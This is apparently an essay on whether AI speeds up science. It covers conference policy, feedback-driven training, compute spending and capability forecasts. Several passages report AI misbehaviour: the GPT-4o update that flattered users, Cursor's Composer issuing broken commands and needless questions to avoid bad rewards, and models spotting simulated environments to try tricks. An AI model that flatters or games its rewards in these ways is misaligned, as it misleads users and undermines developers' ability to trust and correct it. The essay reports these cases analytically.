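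According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier for people to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The organisers expected more mediocre papers, and talks by authors who could not answer basic questions. If each of the 1,665 papers needs three reviews, the 99 members of the programme committee have about 50 reviews each to write or pass on to outside experts, compared with about 24 each if there had been 800 papers.

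STOC therefore changed several rules as an experiment. Besides the limit of five papers, authors must give their names and make their submissions public, which the organisers hope will discourage unfinished drafts. They must also record a 20 to 30 minute video in which at least one of them explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk alone. Everyone may use AI, but authors must tell STOC if they used it for more than light editing. ICLR chose a limit of 20 papers per author, or one paper for authors who have never published at a major AI conference.

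Making the video takes an author's own time, so it is a sensible way to discourage people from submitting papers they have barely read. But reviewers could also use the rule to reject a correct and important proof that no human yet understands well. That may be reasonable for a conference, where people come to learn from each other, but a field that wants to use such proofs will need another place to publish them.

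Nobody can tell from the number of submissions whether the theory of computing is progressing faster. STOC's decisions, due in February 2027, won't show this either, because a five-day meeting has room for a limited number of talks.

### Could more papers slow science down?

A bottleneck can explain why progress grows more slowly than output. In *Could AI slow science?*, an essay from July 2025, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further and argue that extra output can make progress slower. They compare AI for science to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the traffic jam. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

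1. The number of papers published per year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress stayed constant or slowed by the available measures.
2. Scientists can read only a limited number of papers. When there are too many, they turn to the ones that are already famous, and new ideas go unnoticed.
3. Universities reward researchers for publishing many papers, which discourages risky projects that might lead to a single paper after years of work.
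4. AI makes papers easier to produce, so it will worsen both problems.

For the first premise, they cite a survey in which scientists judged Nobel-winning discoveries from later decades to be about as important as those from earlier ones, despite huge growth in funding and staff. They also cite economists' finding that it takes more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of improvement in computer chips and crop yields.

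*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, a 2026 review, notes that the decline in research productivity is disputed, partly because the measurements may be flawed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that one popular measure of "disruptive" papers doesn't count AlphaFold as a breakthrough. Even if progress per paper has fallen, the growing number of papers may not be the cause. If problems have become harder, science might have slowed down much more without the extra papers. Kapoor and Narayanan don't think harder problems can explain the whole slowdown, because new fields keep opening up with easy problems to solve.

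A small example shows when the second premise would slow progress. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 10 are important, and each scientist reads 100 at random. The average scientist comes across one important paper a year. If AI raises the total to 3,000 papers, of which 15 are important, the average scientist comes across one every two years, even though the field produces more good work. But scientists don't read at random. If AI can help them find the 15 important papers, they will be better off than before. The evidence from Bing suggests that AI can at least lead them away from the most famous papers.

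Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about mistakes. Few reviewers check the code behind a paper, and even before chatbots, errors in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Anyone who builds on a wrong result wastes time. AI could also keep a bad theory in use for longer by improving its predictions. Astronomers who believed that the planets went round the Earth could predict their motions very well by adding more small circles to their orbits. They needed a simpler theory, and better predictions would not have led them to it.

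The argument is most convincing for fields where few people check results and careers depend on how many papers a researcher publishes. It applies much less to a company that wants a better chip or a working drug, because a customer or a clinical trial will eventually expose a bad result.

### Can the slow steps catch up?

One reply is that AI can do the checking too. Computers confirmed the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about a day, and automated reviewers took over much of the extra work at the company that He and colleagues studied. STOC 2026 offered authors an optional automated review of their papers. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) argues that AI tools can make reviewing faster and better, and that conferences and journals should change their policies accordingly.

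This reply works best where a proof checker or a good set of tests exists. A program can confirm that a theorem is true, but researchers still have to decide whether it is worth their time. In experimental fields, checking a hypothesis usually requires an experiment. Scientists in these fields already spend part of the time AI saves them on checking, and their lists of untested hypotheses are growing.

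Another reply is that people will move to the steps that remain, as the budget does in Jones's model. The company in the study by He and colleagues found 50% more reviewers, though it would have needed three times as many to give each change the same attention. AI tools are also taking on more of the steps. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, but newer agents can prepare a whole pull request. When Demirer and colleagues used their autocomplete model to predict the effect of supervised agents, it greatly underestimated the gains at the middle steps, which suggests that agents were helping there directly. A bottleneck that limits progress this year may therefore be gone by next year, though this is more likely for reading and judgement than for waiting for mice to age.

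Davidson replies that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strictest bottleneck views, but this depends on which of METR's estimates is right. If larger training runs and better methods normally contribute equally to AI progress, Cotra's formula implies that an overall speed-up of 1.9 requires methods to improve 2.8 times as fast as before. If the search for methods depends equally on labour and on chips for experiments, these combine with θ = −1, and the supply of those chips also grows only at its usual pace, then even unlimited AI labour could make the search at most twice as fast, which is too slow for an overall speed-up of 1.9. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 requires methods to improve only 1.8 times as fast, which AI could achieve by making labour nine times as productive. Only the higher estimate therefore contradicts this version of the bottleneck view, and even that estimate might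 be compatible with it if Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips for experiments than usual.

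## Does wider use make the models themselves more capable?

Better models contributed to the gains that Demirer and colleagues found among programmers, so research would speed up more if wide use also improved the models. Developers can train on users' reactions and use revenue from users to buy chips, and users find out what a model can do. But a chip running a customer's agent can't train the next model at the same time.

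### How does a user's reaction become training data?

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, published a detailed account of its method in March 2026. The agent runs on Composer, a model that Cursor keeps training while customers use it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe this cycle:

1. The editor records how users respond to the agent's work, for example whether they keep its code or complain.
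2. Cursor turns billions of tokens from these sessions into rewards.
3. A training program adjusts the model's weights so that actions with higher rewards become more likely.
4. Cursor tests the new version to make sure it hasn't become worse at anything important.
5. If it passes, customers start using it and the cycle begins again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. If it took a month, the model would learn from an older version's mistakes, which it may no longer make.

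Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the improved version, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. If users had kept 80 of every 100 edits before (an invented figure), they would now keep about 82. This gain is useful but small, and most of Composer's training still takes place in simulated coding environments.

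Detecting such small gains takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 82% by the usual statistical standard, Cursor would need about 6,000 edits from each version. A popular editor can collect that many quickly. A biology laboratory that tested 50 of an AI system's suggestions a year would need about 120 years to collect 6,000 results for one version. A thousand such laboratories could supply both samples within three months, but only if they all sent their results to the developer, including the failures.

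### What goes wrong when developers train on approval?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users and praised bad ideas. It began to withdraw the update three days later. A week after the release, OpenAI wrote that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train the model. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

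Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI then promised to test for flattery, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block releases over problems like this even when the numbers look good. It still considered the ratings useful.

The same thing could easily happen in research. A scientist may give a good rating to an agent that calls a hypothesis promising and a bad one to an agent that finds the flaw. The experiment might settle the matter two years later, but nobody will go back and correct the rating.

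Composer found ways to exploit its rewards too. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which the model tried to use a tool with an invalid command. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this protected it from a bad reward. It also learned to ask unnecessary questions. Suppose that a good edit earns 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0. If the model has a 40% chance of getting an edit right, the edit earns on average

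$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times (-1) = -0.2,$$

so training favours the question, even if the user would rather have seen an attempt. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to notice, because a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. This works for code that users try out straight away, but less well for a conclusion that looks right for years.

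### Which users let developers train on their work?

AI companies can't train on everything their customers type. By default, OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data, and people with personal accounts can opt out. A drug company's records of failed experiments would be excellent training data, but the company has good reasons to keep them from a developer whose next model will also serve rival drug companies.

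Some customers also care how long a developer stores their data. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions data-retention issues with Anthropic's Fable among the reasons for a disappointing quarter. Mathematicians may also become more careful about what they share after the dispute between Buckmaster and OpenAI. Developers will therefore probably get the least data from the scientists whose unpublished work would be most useful for training.

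### How much does customers' money help?

Revenue can improve a model even if the developer never looks at a customer's data. The developer spends the money on chips, its researchers use them for experiments and training runs, and the better models attract more customers. Anthropic's finances show the scale of this cycle. On 26 October 2026 the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies need before they can sell shares to the public, and a week later it added third-quarter results.

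Anthropic's revenue in that quarter was $16.95 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Most of it came from customers who pay for the tokens they use, so revenue depends fairly directly on deployment volume. Compute cost Anthropic 58% of this revenue, or about $9.8 billion, according to Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026). That is more than it spent in the first half of the year. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, compares this with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year.

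Anthropic's revenue is growing more slowly than it was. In the spring, Todd calculated that it had grown at an annualised rate of 81-fold over three months, and thought this couldn't last because there weren't enough chips to serve so many customers. Mowshowitz puts the growth in the third quarter at 45%. Four such quarters would multiply revenue by

$$1.45^4 \approx 4.4,$$

which is still enough to keep up with the growth in compute spending.

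Customers don't have to pay for all of this in advance. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion on hand. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has also committed to buying $895.4 billion of compute. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Investors and suppliers are counting on much wider use than today's, and they would probably be less generous if new customers stopped coming.

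Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for compute gives a rough idea of what the money buys. If a company has twice as many chips for experiments as it would otherwise have had, and its researchers do the same amount of work, its methods improve

$$2^{0.45} \approx 1.37$$

times as fast. But most of the new money only keeps progress going at its old pace, because by Kwa's estimate that pace already relied on a tripling of compute every year. If a company kept its experiment compute at the same level for a year instead, its methods would end the year improving at only

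$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{0.45} \approx 0.61$$

times the usual pace. Revenue can therefore matter a great deal without causing any acceleration.

Wide use can also make chips more expensive. Todd reports that the price of computing power rose by 30% over four months in early 2026, after typically falling by about 30% a year. Quadrupling a budget buys 5.7 times as much compute if prices fall by 30%, but only 3.1 times as much if they rise by 30%.

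### Do better methods matter more than chips?

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for training and running models, has dominated recent gains in capability (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations for training. Kaplan's claim seems to make revenue less important, but he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

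These statements fit together if researchers need most of the compute to find the methods. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training runs typically achieve around 40% of the maximum. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 3{,}600} \approx 69 \text{ million}$$

chip-hours. At Todd's rental price of about $2 an hour, this costs roughly $140 million. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of it served customers. The remaining $6 billion or so would pay for more than 40 such runs. Unless a few models used far more than the others, most of the money must have gone on something else, such as experiments, failed runs and generating training data.

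A few models may well have used more. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov notes that Kaplan's claim covers only "most" of the models, so Mythos and Fable could be exceptions. backslashN adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic isn't leaving out a large part of the training.

The effects of methods and compute are also difficult to separate, because many methods help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A company that could afford only the small run would hardly benefit from the design and might not notice that it works. So some of the progress that Kaplan attributes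 to methods may have needed the chips that customers and investors paid for.

### What do users learn that developers don't know?

Users can get more out of a model without changing its weights. A user finds the instructions, tools and checks that let the model do a job, builds them into a program (often called scaffolding), and shares it with colleagues. Users could keep doing this even if all training stopped, so it matters most for the frozen-model claim.

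Anthropic asked 18 of its researchers how much work on scaffolding could add to Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of such work, as Todd reports. None of them thought this possible for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The sample was small, and Anthropic suspected that further discussion would have lowered the numbers. But the difference between the models makes sense, because scaffolding can only bring out abilities a model already has, and a better model has more of them.

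A close fit between model and tools can also make AI work much cheaper. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, just behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. In a cost comparison, Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in Cursor's agent, while Opus 4.7 cost $4.14 in Anthropic's. At those prices, a research group could make nine attempts with Composer for the price of one with Opus. Cursor adapted the model as well as the tools, so a laboratory that can only write scaffolding would probably save less.

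Developers sometimes build what users learn into the next model. In 2022, researchers found that language models solved many more arithmetic problems when the prompt included the words "Let's think step by step". Developers later trained models to reason this way without being told to, and that work led to reasoning models.

Users' discoveries often spread slowly, though. Factory owners who bought electric motors usually began by replacing the steam engine with one large motor, and it took decades before most of them gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Scientists who use AI also face the problem that their tools can go out of date within months, as Gusev and Bernal Neira's did.

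### Do customers take chips away from research?

So far, Anthropic has used most of its compute for research and training. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on compute for these purposes in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, so customers accounted for 40% of the total. In the first half of 2026, their share was below a third. The two shares come from different sources, so the fall may not be real, but fast growth in customers clearly hasn't displaced research. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", in which AI builds better AI, which would explain why the company reserves so much compute for research.

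Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to see how developers divide their compute. In one week of July, AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

Serving customers takes chips from research in the short run but can pay for more of them later. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 sets $4.5 billion of revenue against the $2.7 billion of compute for customers, so each dollar of that compute brought in

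$$\frac{4.5}{2.7} \approx \$1.67.$$

If Anthropic had moved a dollar's worth of chips from experiments to customers, it would have immediately lost a dollar's worth of research and received $1.67 to spend on compute or anything else. Whether research gains from this depends on there being enough customers and more chips to buy. Anthropic could buy more compute in the third quarter of 2026, but at a high price. Rijo reports that spending $5 billion on short-term compute turned the second quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

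The leading developers can also outbid other chip users for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to increase their shares over the next few years. After that, they could keep growing at this pace only if AI transformed the whole economy.

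Some people would like customers to have more of the chips because this would slow AI down. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap on the share of compute that developers may use to make models more capable. In their illustrative example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, and the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. With Greenblatt's exponent, methods would then improve at

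$$\left(\frac{19}{64}\right)^{0.45} \approx 0.58$$

times the earlier pace. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year.

Their proposal also shows that if Anthropic stopped all research and training, it could run more than three times as many agents for customers on the chips it already has, assuming it still divided its computing power between research, training and customers as it did in early 2026. People who doubt the frozen-model claim usually overlook this increase and imagine today's models running at today's volume.

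### Can AI become good at work it has never practised?

More compute may improve some abilities much more than others. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that even fully automated AI research would not quickly produce AI that excels at everything, because abilities in most fields have to wait for deployment there. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody gets good at most tasks without practice, and neither does a model.
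2. For most tasks, AI companies have text about the task but no record of people carrying it out. Computer code is the main exception.
3. A model that learns more from each example won't help if there are no examples.
4. Simulations won't fill the gap, because a company can't tell whether its model is improving at a task it has no access to. Some facts, such as what customers will choose, don't even exist until the product is on sale.
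5. So AI will become excellent in most fields only after people have put it to work in them.

Reed compares current training to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. Scientific papers are similarly incomplete. A paper may describe the protocol that worked and omit the 40 versions that failed, whereas an agent working in the laboratory would see the failures too.

Reed argues that good scores can mislead, because human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding test. He also cites a company that builds training environments, where an engineer spends a week on each weakness found in a leading model. He thinks this piecemeal work would be unnecessary if practice in one area improved the rest.

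A commenter on Reed's essay replies that models may generalise much better after enough training. The commenter points to "grokking", in which a model that seems only to have memorised its examples suddenly begins to apply the general rule. Nobody knows how much training it would take for this to happen across many fields. The commenter also expects developers to start with industries where deployment is easy and build more general abilities from there.

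A better-supported reply, at least for some fields, is that models can practice in simulation. The chess program AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, because a computer can apply the rules of chess perfectly. The proof checker Lean can verify proofs just as reliably, so developers can train a model on mathematics without any customers. Composer also learned most of its skills in simulations, which Jackson and colleagues say have worked very well. But they found the computer much easier to simulate than the person using it. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that models can also detect that an environment is fake and try tricks they wouldn't use in real work.

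An agent can also learn while it works, without any change to its weights. GPT-5 made protein synthesis cheaper at Ginkgo by reading the results of each round of tests before it planned the next. This is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of Reed's argument, that a model needs training on a task before it can do it well. But GPT-5 still needed a real laboratory and 36,000 tests, which supports his broader point that a model has to get the information from somewhere. Reed doubts that developers could perfect this kind of learning in isolation, because they would need a wide range of real problems to compare methods.

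His argument is therefore weak for mathematics and much of AI research, where developers can practise on their own work, but much stronger for fields where results take months and depend on details that nobody has written down. Wide use would also teach a model most in those fields, if laboratories were willing to share their failures.

### How quickly could any of this happen?

Training on live use can improve a coding agent within hours, and scientists who analyse data with such an agent would benefit almost immediately. Such training will do much less for experimental design within a year. In the hypothetical mouse project, the bench work alone takes 18 months, so an agent that suggested the experiment in December 2026 would get no final result until the middle of 2028.

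Twelve months is ample time for users to learn. If three months of work on scaffolding can make a noticeable difference, a research group could repeat that work several times in a year, though it would probably have to start again with a new model at least once.

A company can turn money into more computing power within a quarter by renting existing chips, as Anthropic did this summer. New data centres usually take more than a year to build, and researchers then need months to run experiments and train a model. Developers have already ordered many of the chips for next year's models, so a customer who signs up in December 2026 will mostly help pay for the models of 2028.

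## How well can anyone forecast the next twelve months?

Few people outside the AI companies have used the models that will come out in 2027, so the claim about next year is a forecast. Some forecasters extend a measured trend, some poll experts, and some name an achievement and a date. Enough of the forecast dates have passed to check how well each approach has worked.

### Where does the time-horizon trend lead?

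Many forecasts start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. In an update on 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. If that pace lasts another year, the horizon will be

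$$27 \times 2^{12/3.6} \approx 270 \text{ hours},$$

or almost seven weeks of full-time work. But from 2019 to early 2025 the doubling time was about seven months. If growth fell back to that rate, the horizon would reach only

$$27 \times 2^{12/7} \approx 90 \text{ hours},$$

a little over two weeks of work.

So far, the longer trend has been too slow. Someone who extended it in March 2025 would have predicted a horizon of

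$$1 \times 2^{20/7} \approx 7 \text{ hours}$$

for November 2026, about a quarter of the actual figure. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, quote METR's own prediction from that time, which was that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years. At the current pace, the horizon will pass a working month (about 167 hours) in September 2027, some two and a half years early, though a model that succeeds half the time has not yet automated the task.

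The trend steepened in stages. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is about 110 days, or tenfold growth in a year. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from early 2026, growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

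### How accurate is the measurement?

METR has few very long tasks, so its estimates are least certain for the best models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an expansion in January from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain too. METR usually has about four engineers attempt each task, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks, because too few engineers succeeded or the timings were unusable.

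*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, in which case the true horizon behind METR's estimate of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. This matters less for a forecast, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, and at the current pace a given horizon would arrive only about four months sooner or later. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks look shorter than they are, and horizons have grown faster than the trend shows.

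Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem. Multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. They refitted the results of 26 AI systems and found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one, but that difficulty rises steadily above 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but nobody knows how the step from 27 to 270 hours compares in difficulty with the one from 2.7 to 27.

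Timing people on longer tasks would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. At the same rate, 50 tasks of 270 hours would cost over eight million dollars, and each attempt would take a person almost seven weeks. Models might have improved further by the time METR had its human times.

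### Do the tasks resemble research?

METR's main tasks come with instructions and a program that scores the result, but most research has neither. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. In METR's update, which included some work of this kind, the models failed to design a useful evaluation and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

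Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It found no acceleration on another measure, a test that models take without external tools, but the earlier data covered only about a year, so the analysis could have missed a change.

According to OpenAI's internal figures, its agents in October completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours for this work, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. METR's measured horizon grows about tenfold a year, so the agents' performance on real research may be a year behind the benchmark. However, Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of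 METR's chart predict. If that continues, the benchmark will predict research performance less well each quarter.

### Is the growth about to level off?

New technologies often improve along an S-curve, which is steep in the middle and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. The first half looks exponential, so a forecaster can't easily tell an S-curve from an exponential at that stage. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models and found that growth passed its turning point on 6 June 2025.

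An S-curve is at half its final height when its growth starts to slow. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists best horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes on either side of the date when the fitted curve reaches that point. The curve should therefore level off at between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that ceiling by January, with a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and the lower end of its confidence interval was above five.

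Ge and colleagues also fitted a second model, in which the horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for its ability to reason step by step. The reasoning curve reached its inflection point on 6 June 2026. Under this model, better reasoning could slightly less than double the horizon after that date, and the language-model curve, which passed its inflection point in 2024, could add little more. At METR's pace, the horizon nearly tripled between 6 June and 20 November.

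Both fits have therefore failed, though Ge and colleagues never offered them as rigorous forecasts and considered continued exponential growth plausible. They explained the trend as the product of several S-curves, which looks exponential as long as new ones keep starting, and that explanation has held up better. Reasoning took over when larger language models were bringing smaller gains, and anyone who extends the trend assumes that something will take over from reasoning. That assumption is less of a problem for a 2027 forecast than for a 2032 one, because developers already have unreleased models that continue the trend.

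### What did panels of forecasters expect?

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It polls AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. One round took place in August and September 2025, with 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report. Spread evenly over the 15 years, this is

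$$1 - 0.4^{1/15} \approx 6\%$$

a year. AI solved one about twelve months later. An event with a 6% chance sometimes happens, so this result alone would not discredit the panel.

The spring 2026 forecasts also underestimated progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April, when the best time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The experts expected a model to reach eight hours at 80% success in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2028. If the 80% horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, it passed eight hours in early October 2026.

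A median also hides a lot of disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel forecasts barely cover the speed of AI research, but METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study on that subject, also with the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts gave a threefold speed-up of AI progress a 20% chance, and superforecasters gave it 8%. The study also covered how such a speed-up would affect the world. This calls for a forecast that assumes progress has tripled, so people who disagree about whether that will happen can still agree about its consequences.

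The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If AI progress triples, the experts, who gave it a 20% chance, will score (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and the superforecasters, who gave it 8%, will score 0.85. If it doesn't, they will score 0.04 and 0.006. METR now estimates a doubling at one company and would not be surprised by a tripling, so the superforecasters' 8% looks low, but the question remains open.

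### How have dated predictions turned out?

OpenAI forecast "very small discoveries" in 2026, which proved far too cautious given its own proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. The rest of the statement has been more accurate. OpenAI expected systems that could "soon" do tasks that take a person days or weeks, and 27 hours is more than three working days. It also expected daily life to feel "surprisingly constant".

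OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern by September 2026 is harder to grade, because OpenAI both set the goal and announced that it had been met. A month later, its agents were still failing at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Some supervisors would accept that failure rate from an intern, especially one that can work all night, and others would not. The same disagreement will arise over OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 unless it lets someone else judge whether the target has been met.

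The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, soon proved too fast on some measures. Commenters on tdo's page noted in August 2025 that the best score on the coding test SWE-bench was 75%, while the scenario had forecast 85% by the end of that month. The steepest curve in its forecast reached an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, but the record was still 1.5 hours the following April. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the scenario was too slow on another measure, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right. AI would then already be speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario forecast for five months later. Several of them wrote the scenario, so they are partly assessing their own work.

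In 2025, Greenblatt saw fairly good arguments for very fast progress, with time horizons perhaps reaching eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than in earlier years, but without very large jumps. This was accurate for 2025, though six months later a model reached 12 hours.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct a forecast during the year it covers. In January 2026, when the record time horizon was about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered this much too conservative. Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and she wrote that agents were unlikely to still fail half of all 24-hour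 tasks after ten more months of such progress. AI Productivity reports that she then expected more than 100 hours by the end of 2026. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her first forecast and far below her second.

METR had since switched to harder tasks. The models might have scored much higher on the old tasks, if those could still distinguish good models from better ones. Whether a forecast is right can therefore depend on which tasks METR is using when the year ends.

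### Which way have the errors run?

The boldest forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were too high, while most forecasts for 2026 were too low. Forecasts from panels and simple trend lines have most consistently been too low, because both give a lot of weight to earlier years, when progress was slower. People who revised their forecasts after a single surprising model sometimes predicted too much progress.

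Forecasts of what AI can do in everyday work have mostly been too high. According to Naam's comparison, the task lengths forecast in *AI 2027* are 111 times those inside OpenAI and 114 times those inside Google, at an 80% success rate. The programmers in METR's early trial also overestimated their own speed.

Hardly any forecasts of AI's effects on the world can be checked yet. Amodei's prediction for biology covers five to ten years, and Acemoglu's for the economy covers ten. Even so, forecasters have become more confident that the effects will be large. Among experts who answered LEAP's question in both 2025 and 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%.

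Benchmark results in 2027 will therefore probably be above the panels' median forecasts, but research practice is unlikely to change as quickly.

### What do forecasters expect for 2027?

The most detailed recent forecast, by Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, concerns when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. By their rough definition, a company has one when it would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without any AI. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

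They used several methods, which gave these dates:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's ability to choose good experiments in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
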